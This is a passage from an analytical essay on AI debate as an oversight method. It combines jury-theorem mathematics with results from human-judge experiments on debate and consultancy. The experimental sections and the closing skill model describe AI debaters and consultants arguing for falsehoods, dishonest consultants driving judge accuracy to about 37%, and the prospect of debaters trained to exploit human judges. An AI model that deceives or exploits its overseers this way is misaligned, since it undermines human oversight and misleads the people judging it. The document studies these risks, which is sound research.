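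## The view that the question decides, not the average juror

On a third view, jurors' accuracy varies from question to question, whereas optimists and pessimists both tend to treat it as a single level that debate raises or lowers. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) point out in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* that people who are usually right about a class of questions can still be usually wrong about particular questions in it. A panel votes on one question at a time, so the jurors' accuracy on that question is what matters, and their average accuracy can be a poor guide to it.

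Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of a government that asks a group of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. The economists do better than chance on such questions, and they never confer. But suppose the available figures make the banks look healthier than they are, and most of the economists read them with the same faulty assumptions. Asking a hundred more economists would not help, because the same figures would mislead most of them too.

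### One transcript, many readers

Jurors who vote in secret after an AI debate are in the same position as the economists, because they all read the same transcript. Dietrich and Spiekermann call anything that influences more than one vote a "common cause", including shared evidence such as a transcript, a shared theory, or weather that gives everyone a headache.

Suppose jurors judging AI debates are right 95% of the time on 40% of questions, and 45% of the time on the other 60%. Someone who doesn't know which kind of question the panel has should give any juror a 65% chance of being right. If one juror turns out to have voted correctly, the estimate for the next rises to 74%, because the question is probably one of the easier ones. If the first juror was wrong, the estimate falls to 48%. But for a given question and transcript, the second juror's chance of being right is either 95% or 45%,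 regardless of how the first juror voted.

The usual statement of Condorcet's theorem assumes that votes are independent when only the correct answer is held fixed. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, show that this makes the votes independent if the correct answer is the only thing that influences more than one vote, which is rare. In most other cases, the votes are independent only when all the common causes are held fixed as well.

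In *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, Dietrich (2008) describes a problem with holding all this fixed. Jurors' votes are independent on one fully described question, but nobody can usually tell whether most of them are right without already knowing the answer. It is plausible that people are right more than half the time over a broad class of questions, but then their votes are correlated. Dietrich thinks people often overlook this because they defend the jurors' competence by imagining many different trials and their independence by imagining a single trial.

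Dietrich and List's *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (2004) comes closest to modelling a panel that reads one transcript. Its jurors share the same evidence and have no other access to the facts. As the jury grows, the majority's accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. Extra jurors add readings of the transcript but no new information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry contrasts this with doctors who each run a new test on the same patient. Each extra doctor adds information, although something unusual about the patient's body could still spoil all the tests.

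Organisers could imitate the doctors by giving each juror a separate debate on the same question. Suppose 70% of the possible transcripts leave jurors 80% accurate, and the other 30% leave them 10% accurate. If a very large panel all reads the same transcript, it is right 70% of the time. If every juror reads a different transcript, each is right 59% of the time, and a panel of 101 is right about 97% of the time. But if jurors' average accuracy across all transcripts were below 50%, separate debates would make a large panel almost certain to be wrong.

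### What a very large panel gets right

Dietrich and Spiekermann replace Condorcet's theorem with one that allows for misleading questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry calls it the competence-sensitive jury theorem. It has two premises:

- **Independence given the problem:** the jurors' votes are independent once the question and all the common causes are fixed.
- **Tendency to competence:** all jurors are equally accurate on a given question, and for any margin ε, an accuracy of ½ + ε is at least as common among questions as an accuracy of ½ − ε. Questions that 60% of jurors get right must be at least as common as questions that 40% get right, for example.

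If both hold, larger panels are right more often, but their accuracy need not approach 100%. With p for accuracy on the question, and the probabilities taken over all the questions a panel might face, it approaches

Pr(p > ½) + ½ · Pr(p = ½).

A very large panel is almost certainly right on questions where a juror's chance of being right is above one half, and almost certainly wrong where it is below. At exactly one half, the vote is a coin toss. So if 80% of questions are above one half and the other 20% are misleading, the panel is right 80% of the time.

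One of Dietrich and Spiekermann's illustrations satisfies both premises. Jurors' accuracy is 100% on a tenth of the questions, 80% on a fifth, 60% on 35%, 40% on a fifth, 20% on a tenth, and zero on the remaining 5%. A single juror is right 57% of the time, a panel of 11 about 61%, and a panel of 101 about 65%, which is close to the limit as panels grow.

A larger panel does better because questions where jurors are more than 50% accurate offset those where they are less than 50% accurate. A panel's chance of being right on a question where jurors are 60% accurate and its chance on one where they are 40% accurate always add up to one. If the two kinds of question are equally common, the panel gets half of them right on average, whatever its size. Size matters only when one kind is more common, and under the second premise that is always the kind above 50%.

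Without the second premise, the formula for the limit still holds, but a larger panel may do worse than a smaller one. In *Independent Opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann consider a simple case in which accuracy is p on every easy question and 1 − p on every hard one. Larger panels do better if most questions are easy, and worse if most are hard. When the two accuracies are not equally far from one half, larger panels can do worse even if most questions are easy. For example, if accuracy is 95% on three-fifths of questions and 45% on the rest, a single juror is right 75% of the time, a panel of 101 about 66%, and a very large panel 60%.

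### Averages that point the wrong way

The table below compares two mixtures of questions with the result that someone would predict from the average alone.

| Jurors on the panel | 40% of questions at 95%, 60% at 45% | Predicted from the 65% average | 60% of questions at 55%, 40% at 20% | Predicted from the 41% average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 65% | 41% | 41% |
| 11 | 62% | 85% | 38% | 27% |
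| 101 | 49% | over 99% | 51% | 3% |
| No limit | 40% | 100% | 60% | 0% |

The panel's accuracy on each mixture is a weighted average of its accuracy on the two kinds of question. In the 65% mixture, a panel of 101 is almost always right on the easy questions and right about 15.6% of the time on the misleading ones, so its overall accuracy is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.156, or about 49%. In the 41% mixture, the same panel is right about 84% of the time on questions where jurors are 55% accurate and almost never right where they are 20% accurate, so its overall accuracy is 0.6 × 0.84, or about 51%.

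With the 65% mixture, the best panel has three members and is right 65.2% of the time. Every larger panel does worse, because accuracy on the easy questions has almost no room to improve while accuracy on the misleading ones keeps falling. With the 41% mixture, panels get slightly worse up to seven members, then recover, but they need 23 members to beat a single juror. An experiment with small panels could therefore suggest that pooling votes reduces accuracy, even though it would improve the accuracy of a panel of a hundred.

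Average accuracy includes correct votes beyond the number needed for a majority. On a question with 95% accuracy, about 96 members of a 101-person panel vote correctly, when 51 would be enough. The other 45 correct votes raise the average, but they don't change the result on another question where the panel falls five votes short. So knowing whether average accuracy is above or below one half isn't enough to tell how often a majority will be right.

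Average accuracy does set some bounds on how often a very large panel is right. If the average, A, is above one half, the panel must be right on more than 2A − 1 of the questions. It comes closest to that minimum when jurors are always right on some questions and right just under half the time on the rest. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges averaged 84% after debates. If a large population of jurors matched that average, a very large panel could be right on as few as 68% of questions. An average above 75% would guarantee that the panel was right on most questions. If A is below one half, a very large panel can be right on up to 2A of the questions, or 82% when A is 41%.

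These bounds describe panels of unlimited size, and real panels may stay far from them. In another example from Dietrich and Spiekermann, jurors are 99% accurate on half the questions and 49% accurate on the rest, so their average accuracy is 74%, but the panel's accuracy approaches 50% as it grows. Because 49% is so close to one half, a panel of 101 is still right about 71% of the time, and a panel of 1,001 about 63%. Misleading questions harm a panel of ordinary size most when juror accuracy on them is several points below one half.

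A change to the debate procedure can raise jurors' average accuracy and still make a panel worse. Suppose jurors start at 60% accuracy on half the questions and 52% on the other half. A new debate format raises the 60% to 90% but lowers the 52% to 48%. Average accuracy rises from 56% to 69%, so the format would look successful in an experiment with single judges. But the accuracy of a panel of 101 falls from about 82% to about 67%. To help a very large panel, a format has to move juror accuracy on some questions from below 50% to above it. Dietrich and Spiekermann make the same point about education and discussion, which can raise the limit on a panel's accuracy when adding members cannot. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, discussion can be expected to help in most cases, but it can also spread misleading evidence or give a bad opinion leader influence.

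The wording of the answers can also split questions into easy and misleading ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives the example of a claim that global temperature will rise by 2.3 degrees. A claim this precise is hard to believe even when it is true. Suppose one such claim in ten is true, and jurors accept 20% of the true ones and reject 95% of the false ones. Their average accuracy is 87.5%, and a very large panel is right 90% of the time, but only because it rejects every claim, including the true ones. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by having the debaters defend two equally specific answers.

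### Jurors who differ on the same question

Real jurors differ in accuracy even on a single question, but these differences do much less harm than differences between questions. Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989), in *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, keep the assumption of independent votes but let each juror have a different accuracy. As the panel grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right if the jurors' mean accuracy is above one half, and almost certain to be wrong if it is below, however unevenly accuracy is spread among them. If the mean is exactly one half, it does not determine the outcome, and even a very large panel can be right anywhere from 39% to 61% of the time.

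This mean is taken over people, with the question held fixed. It is a good guide because the panel counts all the votes on that question together and never adds them to votes on another. A juror who is right 90% of the time can therefore make up for one who is right 20% of the time.

In very small panels, the mean accuracy can also be misleading. Owen and colleagues describe three jurors with accuracies of 72%, 72% and zero. Their mean is 48%, but the majority is right 51.8% of the time, because it is right whenever the two better jurors both are. With accuracies of 100%, 28% and 28%, the mean is 52%, but the majority is right only 48.2% of the time. For three jurors, such a reversal is possible only if the mean is between about 47.1% and 52.9%. By the same formula, the range for 101 jurors is about 49.8% to 50.2%, which is narrow enough to ignore.

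The jurors' mean accuracy also has to stay far enough above one half as the panel grows. *When is Condorcet's Jury Theorem valid?* (Berend and Paroush, 1998) derives the exact conditions for independent jurors of unequal accuracy. *More, better or different?* (Arrhenius and Markström, 2024) restates a version of this result, in which the majority's chance of being right approaches one if the mean's margin over one half, multiplied by the square root of the number of jurors, grows without limit. It also restates an earlier result by Philip Boland that allows the average to replace a single accuracy shared by all jurors.

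Enlarging a panel doesn't make it more accurate if the jurors' average margin above 50% shrinks too fast. A panel of 101 with a mean accuracy of 55% is right about 84% of the time if all its members are equally accurate. If the organisers enlarge it to about 10,000 by recruiting people who pay less attention, the mean might fall to 50.5%. The panel would then be a hundred times larger with a tenth of the margin, so it would still be right about 84% of the time. If the mean fell any further, the larger panel would be less accurate than the original.

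Arrhenius and Markström also describe a result by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding about the best way to distribute a fixed amount of accuracy across a panel. Three jurors who are each right 70% of the time reach a correct majority 78.4% of the time. Three jurors with accuracies of 100%, 100% and 10% have the same mean accuracy, but their majority is always right. Arrhenius and Markström warn against treating this as evidence for diversity, since the second panel succeeds only because two of its jurors are never wrong.

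They go further and claim that an unequal panel with a mean above one half is never less accurate than an equal panel with the same mean. This is false for small panels whose mean is only slightly above one half. Three jurors who are each right 52% of the time reach a correct majority 53% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the panel of 100%, 28% and 28%. Owen and colleagues calculate that the claim holds for three jurors once the mean is above 62.5%, and for 101 jurors once it is above about 50.4%.

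On a misleading question, differences in accuracy among jurors make a correct majority less likely, not more. Three jurors who are each right 30% of the time reach a correct majority 21.6% of the time. If two are never right and the third is right 90% of the time, their average accuracy is still 30%, but the majority is never correct.

These differences don't matter if organisers draw every juror at random from the same large population, but they do matter if organisers use quotas. As before, a panel of 101 drawn at random from an even mixture of people who are 30% accurate and people who are 80% accurate is right about 84% of the time. Reserving 50 seats for one group and 51 for the other raises this to 87% or 89%, depending on which group gets the odd seat. The quotas help because they rule out panels that happen to contain too many people from the weaker group. If the population's mean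 accuracy were well below one half, quotas would hurt, because they would rule out panels that happen to contain unusually many people from the stronger group.

A guarantee for panels of any odd size needs a stronger assumption about each juror. In *A nonasymptotic Condorcet jury theorem*, Ben-Yashar and Paroush (2000) assume that every juror is more than 50% accurate and show that the majority is more likely to be right than a juror picked at random. The same is true of the majority of a smaller odd-sized group chosen at random from the panel. The panel may still do worse than its best juror. With accuracies of 90%, 55% and 55%, the majority is right 74.8% of the time, compared with 66.7% for the average juror and 90% for the best. Organisers who can't identify the best juror in advance would still do better with the panel than with one juror picked at random.

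### How finely to describe a question

The competence-sensitive theorem holds fixed everything that influences more than one juror. A critic may ask why it doesn't also fix what influences only one, such as who slept badly or who skimmed the last round. With enough of this detail, every vote would be certain, each panel would be simply right or wrong, and saying that jurors are 45% accurate on a question would be meaningless. Dietrich accepts that this is a real difficulty. Even fixing only the common causes may remove most of the chance from the votes, because jurors who all see the same evidence and respond to nothing else will vote the same way every time.

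Dietrich replies by holding the common causes fixed and letting the private ones vary by chance. Private causes are facts that affect only one juror's vote, such as a bad night or a missed sentence, and they can differ from juror to juror. The distinction matters for a majority vote because mistakes from private causes tend to cancel in a large panel, while mistakes from a common cause, such as a misleading transcript, do not.

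A second reply applies when the panel is chosen by lot. Even if the transcript and a person's character fully determine that person's vote, the organisers don't know in advance who will be on the panel. An accuracy of 45% then means that 45% of the eligible population would vote correctly, and the chance comes from the draw. In the extreme case where everyone votes the same way on each question, accuracy on a question is either 100% or zero, and a panel of any size does exactly as well as a single juror.

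It is harder to decide which class of questions to use when estimating how many are misleading. Dietrich notes that one could make anyone look incompetent by collecting only the questions they get wrong. He expects misleading cases to be a minority in a natural class, such as all criminal trials, but this may not hold for the questions that trained debaters steer towards.

Dietrich and Spiekermann also argue that a majority of misleading questions would not last, because people who noticed that they were usually wrong could vote against their own judgement and usually be right. But lay jurors rarely find out whether they were right, so few could make this correction, and even those who did find out might see no reason to change. In the 65% mixture, a juror who kept score would be pleased with their score, although a very large panel of similar people would be wrong on 60% of the questions.

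## What human judges have scored after AI debates

In the main experiments with evenly matched debaters, human judges' average scores after a debate have ranged from about 58% to 88%. The lowest average comes from the experiment whose judges were most like an ordinary jury, and some groups of judges in that experiment stayed below 50%.

### Questions about a story

In the earliest of these experiments, the debaters were people. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, paid experienced writers to read science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words and argue for either the correct answer to a question or a tempting wrong one, with a few quotations as evidence. They gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to pick an answer. Some workers saw only the story, some also saw the quotations, and some saw the quotations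 and both arguments. Workers were most accurate with the quotations and no arguments, both individually and in majority votes of three.

The two arguments in that study didn't respond to each other, which might be why they didn't help. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They kept the better half of 32 freelance judges and gave them up to five minutes with the story for each judgment. The judges picked the correct answer 74.8% of the time without any arguments and 72.2% of the time with arguments and counter-arguments. They could also abstain, and without the abstentions the figures are 81% and 78%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

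In both studies the judges could search the story, so the arguments added less. Michael and colleagues hid the story, as did Khan and colleagues, so their judges had only the arguments and the marked quotations. The judges in the study by Michael and colleagues learned nearly everything they knew about the question from the debate. In 91% of those debates, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

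The 84% accuracy that Michael and colleagues reported came from debates between people. When GPT-4 argued instead, judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancy, so having an opponent made no measurable difference. The 19 judges weren't typical lay people, since 12 came from a university debate team and the group took turns debating and judging.

Khan and colleagues used AI debaters and judges from outside the research team. Judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancy. Given only the question and the two answers, they were right 60% of the time, though on a different set of questions. These judges had more preparation than a juror would get. The researchers trained 30 people, kept the 21 who agreed most with one another and gave the best explanations, and had them practise for weeks before the main test.

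The marked quotations probably explain much of this success. Four-fifths of the judges who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotations. Khan and colleagues read through the debates that judges got wrong and found that the honest debater had chosen poor quotations in 67% of them, while false intuitions had misled the judge in only 5%. They warn that without verified quotations, a liar could invent a different plot and the judge could not tell.

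Stories suit this kind of check unusually well because the answer depends only on the text, and a short passage is often enough to show it. In a dispute about a medical treatment, jurors might see an accurate quotation from a real study and still be unable to tell whether the study was any good.

### Two debaters who both get better

Khan and colleagues found that an AI judge became more accurate as the debaters on both sides improved, which suggests that skill did not help liars more than honest debaters. They built 20 debaters from four language models. Some debaters wrote several drafts of each argument and let another model choose the most persuasive. The debaters earned ratings by competing against one another. Each then argued against a copy of itself, and the judge was right more often when the two copies had a higher rating. The judge was right less often when consultants were more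 persuasive.

The evidence from human judges is thinner. Khan and colleagues had people judge debates by two weaker models and found lower accuracy than with their GPT-4 debaters, but the questions were different. Accuracy was also nearly the same for both weaker models, although the AI judges had given them very different ratings. Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that people and AI judges find different things persuasive.

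In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges were more accurate with skilled human debaters (84%) than with GPT-4 (78%). A gap of that size would often arise by chance with 154 human debates and 87 GPT-4 debates. The human debaters' better quotations could also explain it, since GPT-4 quoted less than half as much per round and often repeated itself.

Within the range of skill tested, these results favour the optimistic view. None of the AI debaters had trained for long against human judges, so the results don't test the prediction that such training would teach them to exploit people's errors. Choosing the best of 16 drafts applies much less pressure than long training would.

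### Claims on which judges already had opinions

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, by Rahman and colleagues (2025), describes an experiment with claims about COVID-19, such as how well homemade masks work compared with surgical ones. People can hold strong opinions about such claims before a debate, unlike opinions about a story they haven't read. From 650 candidates, the researchers chose 34 judges who accepted the scientific mainstream on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it. Two copies of GPT-4o argued over whether each claim was true, and the judges could question them over three rounds.

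Judges with mainstream beliefs went from 64.2% correct before the debate to 71.1% after it, and sceptical judges from 62.0% to 69.0%. Over all 448 debates, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. The two groups started almost level, so a sceptical outlook barely reduced accuracy on these claims. Debate helped people with opposing outlooks, but the experiment included no group that started out mostly wrong. Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges.

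Consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues without an opponent, left average accuracy almost unchanged, at 61.4% before and 60.0% after. But judges were right about 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth and only about 37% of the time, well below one half, when it argued for a falsehood. These two percentages combine the figures that Rahman and colleagues give for each type of session. Of the judges with mainstream beliefs who began with the right answer and then met a consultant arguing against it, only 39.5% kept their answer.

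GPT-4o misled most of these judges when nobody contradicted it, but adding an equally capable opponent largely prevented this. The optimists' case can hold even if AI systems are good at lying, as long as they are better at exposing one another's lies.

### Lay judges and a stronger model

Carro and colleagues came closest to a lay juror's situation. They recruited about 690 people online for five experiments and kept 507 after exclusions. They used Claude Opus 4.5, a much more capable model than GPT-4o, for both debaters. Each person judged one session on an unfamiliar technical subject. The judges had no hidden text to reason about and no software to identify which evidence was real.

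The participants first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build reliable ones. They then chose between two more specific statements on the same subject. In this example, the true one was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and gave up because the idea was not viable. After reading three rounds of debate, they chose again.

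Carro and colleagues report these results for people who judged alone:

- **Debate:** accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among 92 people.
- **Debate, then a related question:** 89 people read a debate on one statement and then answered a question about another in the same subject. They were right 50.6% of the time on the first question, before the debate, and 58.4% of the time on the second, after it.
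- **Consultancy:** accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8% among 80 people.

People became more confident after consultancy without becoming more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 0–100 scale, compared with 58 to 68 after debate. The 48.8% accuracy is just below chance, but with 80 people it could easily have come from a group whose true accuracy was 50% or somewhat higher.

The improvement after debate is unlikely to be due to chance. Of the 92 people, 19 switched from the wrong answer to the right one and only 4 switched the other way. If debate had no effect, the two numbers should have been about equal.

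### Is 57.6% above one half?

Accuracy can improve without rising above 50%. Here, 53 of 92 people (57.6%) answered correctly. The standard error is the square root of 0.576 × 0.424 / 92, or about 5.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far on each side, from roughly 47% to 68%. Because that range includes 50%, this result alone doesn't show that most lay people would choose correctly after such debates. If the true figure is 57.6%, a study would need about 160 people to exclude 50%.

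Two other groups in the same project read the same kind of debate and answered individually before discussing it. In one, 80 of 127 people were right, and in the other, 57 of 105. Across all three groups, 190 of 324 people were right, or 58.6%, with an interval from about 53% to 64%. The interval excludes 50%, but it treats people who judged the same question as independent. On average, lay readers of these debates probably did slightly better than chance.

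The study's design also only partly explains the starting accuracy of 41.3%. Carro and colleagues wanted about half of each group to hold the mistaken general belief, so that they could see debate correct errors as well as cause them. They say the groups were already fairly balanced, and where one wasn't, they removed some people at random from the larger side. They also wrote the false statements to be plausible. This kept accuracy before the debate low, but the other four groups, with similar mixtures of beliefs, together began at 51%.

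The low start may be partly due to chance, which would make the 16-point gain an overestimate. Among all 324 readers, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of about 10 points.

The average also combines two very different groups. In the main debate experiment, accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2% among people with the correct general belief, and from 20.0% to 44.4% among people with the mistaken one. Debate helped the second group more, but its accuracy stayed below half. Across the three groups of readers, 63 of the 143 people with mistaken beliefs (44%) chose correctly. The interval runs from about 36% to 52%, so the evidence that this group scores below half is suggestive but not conclusive.

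One rule of the experiment may have made lying harder. Each debater had to keep to the general position behind its statement, so the one defending the false account of American policy also had to deny that reliable supersonic aircraft existed. Its opponent could mention Concorde, a supersonic airliner that entered passenger service in 1976. Without the rule, the lying debater could have conceded that Concorde flew and disputed only what the American government did, a narrower lie that would probably have been harder to expose.

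The honest side could not prove its facts. Carro and colleagues took the true statements from reliable sources but didn't have experts in each field check them, so a few of the answers counted as wrong might be defensible.

### How far wrong jurors can start

Carro and colleagues report how often debate changed people's minds in each direction, which makes it possible to estimate how badly jurors can start and still end up above one half. Of the 324 readers, about 35% of those who began with the wrong answer switched to the right one, and about 16% of those who began with the right answer gave it up. If a share s begins with the right answer and these rates apply, the share that is right after the debate is

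0.84s + 0.35(1 − s).

Most jurors would end with the right answer if more than about 31% began with it. If 40% began with it, debate would raise the share to about 55%, turning a wrong majority into a right one. If 20% did, the share would rise only to about 45%.

Rahman and colleagues report similar rates for confident judges. Debate corrected 33% of those who were more than 70% confident in a wrong answer and misled 13% of those who were equally confident in a right one. With these rates, the threshold is again about 31%. Judges who were at most 40% confident changed their minds more readily. Debate corrected 62% of those who were wrong, so most jurors in a jury of such judges would end up right even if all of them began wrong.

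The calculation assumes that debate persuades people equally well on every question, which is probably too generous. If nearly everyone starts with the same wrong answer, that answer usually has some appeal, which the debater defending it can use. Jurors might then change their minds less often than average, which would put the threshold above 31%.

### Votes and discussions

Carro and colleagues calculated majority votes from the answers of people who had not voted as a group. They sorted the answers into 72 groups of three, each from people who had read a debate on the same question. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When the researchers weighted each vote by the person's confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%.

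The interval around 62.5% runs from about 51% to 74%, so majority votes were probably right more than half the time too. Their gain of 19 points is larger than the gain for individuals, but debate had already improved individual accuracy, and voting enlarges any change that crosses 50%, which explains most of the difference. If each juror is right 58.6% of the time, Condorcet's formula gives a panel of three an accuracy of 62.8%, almost exactly what Carro and colleagues observed. If each juror is right 48.5% of the time, the formula gives 47.7%.

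Half the panels had a majority of people with the correct general belief, and these were right 83.3% of the time after the debate. The other half had a majority with the mistaken belief and were right 41.7% of the time (15 of 36 panels). This sample is too small to be sure that such panels are right less than half the time, but the result is what we would expect from the individual scores.

Confidence-weighted voting did slightly better than ordinary majority voting, because people who were more confident after the debate were also right more often. The difference was two panels out of 72, which is too small to show that organisers should prefer one method to the other.

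In two experiments, discussing a debate made people more confident but not clearly more accurate. In the first, people who discussed the debate in groups were right 63.0% of the time after reading it and 62.2% after talking it over. In the second, each participant discussed the debate with two AI models, one arguing for each answer, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance. A panel that deliberates may therefore report its verdict with more confidence than it would after a silent vote, without being more likely to be right.

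Carro and colleagues ran similar experiments with panels of AI judges. Since the models already knew many of the answers, the researchers instructed some of them to hold the mistaken belief. Debate raised the accuracy of majority votes by three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 from 50.5% to 53.8%, which could be chance, and increasing the panel to seven made no reliable difference. In panels of three that then discussed the debate, reading it had already moved the copies further towards their starting belief. Accuracy rose from 91% to 97% among copies with the correct belief and fell from 11% to 4% among those with the mistaken one.

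Requiring these AI panels to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% after the debate to 44.0% after the discussion, mainly because panels that had been right switched to a wrong answer. In discussions that didn't require agreement, a copy that disagreed with the majority was more likely to give up its answer when that answer was right than when it was wrong.

Mixed panels of seven different models with different assigned backgrounds did improve with discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3%. The models and the backgrounds changed together, so the result doesn't show which mattered.

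AI judges without an assigned belief also varied widely. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. The Gemma result is the clearest case in these experiments of debate taking a judge from well above one half to roughly chance or below. It shows that two evenly matched debaters can leave a judge worse off than no debate would. But Gemma is a weak AI model, and human judges in the same project improved.

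### What the averages cannot show

Average accuracy above one half can include questions on which most jurors are wrong. Researchers can find such questions only if many people judge each one. In the experiments by Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues, an average of only about three or four people judged a debate on each question. The first study by Parrish and colleagues does show results for each question, but only three workers answered each one in each condition. If 55% of the population would answer a question correctly, the majority of three randomly chosen people will be wrong about 43% of the time, so a wrong majority among three people is weak evidence that most people would get the question wrong.

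The 72 panels of Carro and colleagues can't settle the matter either. If jurors were 58.5% accurate on every question, panels of three would be right 62.6% of the time. If jurors were 80% accurate on half the questions and 37% accurate on the other half, which gives the same average, panels of three would be right 60.3% of the time. Seventy-two panels are far too few to distinguish these two figures, but a panel of 101 would be right about 96% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second.

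Khan and colleagues have the best evidence on individual questions. They collected about ten judgments of debates on each of 47 questions and found that accuracy varied less from question to question after debate than after consultancy. When they combined several people's answers to the same question, weighting votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%, the equivalent of only one or two wrong answers in 47.

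Misleading questions were rare in that experiment, because if a tenth of the questions had been strongly misleading, combining votes could hardly have raised accuracy above 90%. But the researchers had chosen questions that careful readers of the story all answered correctly and rated as unambiguous, and the debaters could quote the story to prove their points. Misleading questions may not be as rare in subjects where jurors have to take the facts on trust.

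Even ten judgments per question leave a lot of uncertainty. If only 45% of the population would answer a question correctly, at least six of ten judges will still get it right about a quarter of the time. Measuring accuracy on one question to within five percentage points takes nearly 400 people. Carro and colleagues had responses from 507 people for 100 questions and would have needed almost 40,000 to measure each question that precisely.

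The studies also differ in too many ways to tell why accuracy was 88% in Khan and colleagues' study but 58% in Carro and colleagues'. Carro and colleagues had less experienced judges, more capable debaters, no verified quotations and subjects on which many people held false beliefs. Any of these could have lowered accuracy. To test whether stronger debaters were the reason, researchers would have to change the debaters while keeping the judges, questions and rules the same.

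### The results side by side

The "before" column gives accuracy before the debate, or without a debate in the studies of story questions. The last column lists groups that scored below 50%, even if the sample was too small to rule out chance.

| Study | Judges | Questions | Before | After debate | Groups below one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 194 online workers | Stories, with 90 seconds to search the text | Highest with quotations alone | No gain from arguments | None reported |
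| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 16 selected freelancers | Stories, with five minutes to search the text | 74.8% | 72.2% | None reported |
| Michael and colleagues | 19 people, mostly practised debaters | Stories hidden from the judge | About 50%, by the judges' own estimates | 84% with human debaters, 78% with GPT-4 | None reported |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 trained and selected judges | Stories hidden from the judge | 60% | 88% | None reported |
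| Rahman and colleagues | 68 people, half of them sceptics | Claims about COVID-19 | 63.2% | 70.1% | None after debate; about 37% after a dishonest consultant |
| Carro and colleagues, judging alone | 92 lay people | Little-known science and technology | 41.3% | 57.6% | People with the mistaken belief, 44.4% |
| Carro and colleagues, majority vote | 72 groups of three | The same | 43.1% | 62.5% | Panels with a mistaken majority, 41.7% |
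| Carro and colleagues, votes weighted by confidence | The same 72 groups | The same | 45.8% | 65.3% | Panels with a mistaken majority, 44.4% |
| Carro and colleagues, group discussion | 127 lay people | The same | 52.0% | 63.0%, then 62.2% after discussion | People with the mistaken belief, 48.0% |

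## When the better arguer is on the wrong side

Most of the experiments with AI debaters and human judges had copies of one model debate each other, so neither side was more skilled. A real panel might hear a liar who argues better than its honest opponent. The verdict then depends on whether the liar's advantage in skill is larger than the advantage its opponent gets from arguing for the truth.

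### Putting truth and skill on one scale

Log-odds make the two comparable. If 60% of jurors would choose the correct answer and 40% the wrong one, the odds of a correct vote are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41. At 50% accuracy the odds are 1 and the log-odds are zero. Suppose that having the correct answer adds a fixed amount T to the log-odds, and that the wrong side's lead in skill takes away an amount L. Jurors' accuracy on the question is then

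1 / (1 + e^(−(T − L))).

With equal debaters L is zero, so accuracy in their debates reveals T. Once L is larger than T, accuracy falls below one half.

Elo points, which chess players use to rate one another, give a more familiar measure of a lead in skill. A player who leads by 400 points has odds of 10 to 1 of winning, and one who leads by 100 points wins about 64% of the time. If jurors have accuracy p after a debate between equals, the lead that brings them down to 50% is

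400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)).

Lay readers in the experiments by Carro and colleagues were right nearly 60% of the time. At 60%, a lead of about 70 points for the debater on the wrong side is enough to lower jurors' accuracy to 50%. The trained judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment were right 88% of the time, and at that level the lead would have to be about 346 points.

| Accuracy with equal debaters | Lead that brings jurors to 50% | Accuracy if the liar leads by 100 points | By 200 points | By 400 points |
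|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70 points | 46% | 32% | 13% |
| 70% | 147 points | 57% | 42% | 19% |
| 80% | 241 points | 69% | 56% | 29% |
| 88% | 346 points | 80% | 70% | 42% |

A panel magnifies these changes. In the first row, a lead of 100 points lowers a juror's accuracy from 60% to 46%, but it lowers the accuracy of a panel of 101 from about 98% to about 20%.

The threshold for lay readers is also uncertain. The interval around Carro and colleagues' result ran from about 53% to 64%, so the lead that would cancel the truth's advantage could be anywhere from about 20 to 100 points.

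An experiment that assigns sides at random could miss how poorly jurors do when the stronger debater is wrong. Suppose jurors would be right 60% of the time with equally skilled debaters, but one debater is rated 200 points higher. Jurors are then right 83% of the time when the stronger debater has the correct answer and 32% of the time when it has the wrong one. The average is 57%, only slightly below 60%, but the majority of a 101-juror panel would almost always side with the stronger debater and so be right only half the time.

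This model is an illustration, and its assumptions may well be wrong. It treats skill as a single number that helps a liar as much as an honest debater. If skill mostly helps expose lies, the truth advantage grows as both debaters improve, as it did with the AI judge in Khan and colleagues' experiment. If a debater was trained to exploit one kind of judge, its rating against other opponents may understate its effect on that judge. T also varies between questions, and on some of them most jurors choose the wrong answer even when the debaters are equally skilled, so the liar doesn't need to be the better debater.

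Researchers could measure T and L directly by having a stronger and a weaker AI debate each question twice, swapping sides the second time, with enough lay judges for each debate to estimate their accuracy on that question. The closest experiment so far gave one of two otherwise equal debaters a more persuasive style.

### One side with a more persuasive style

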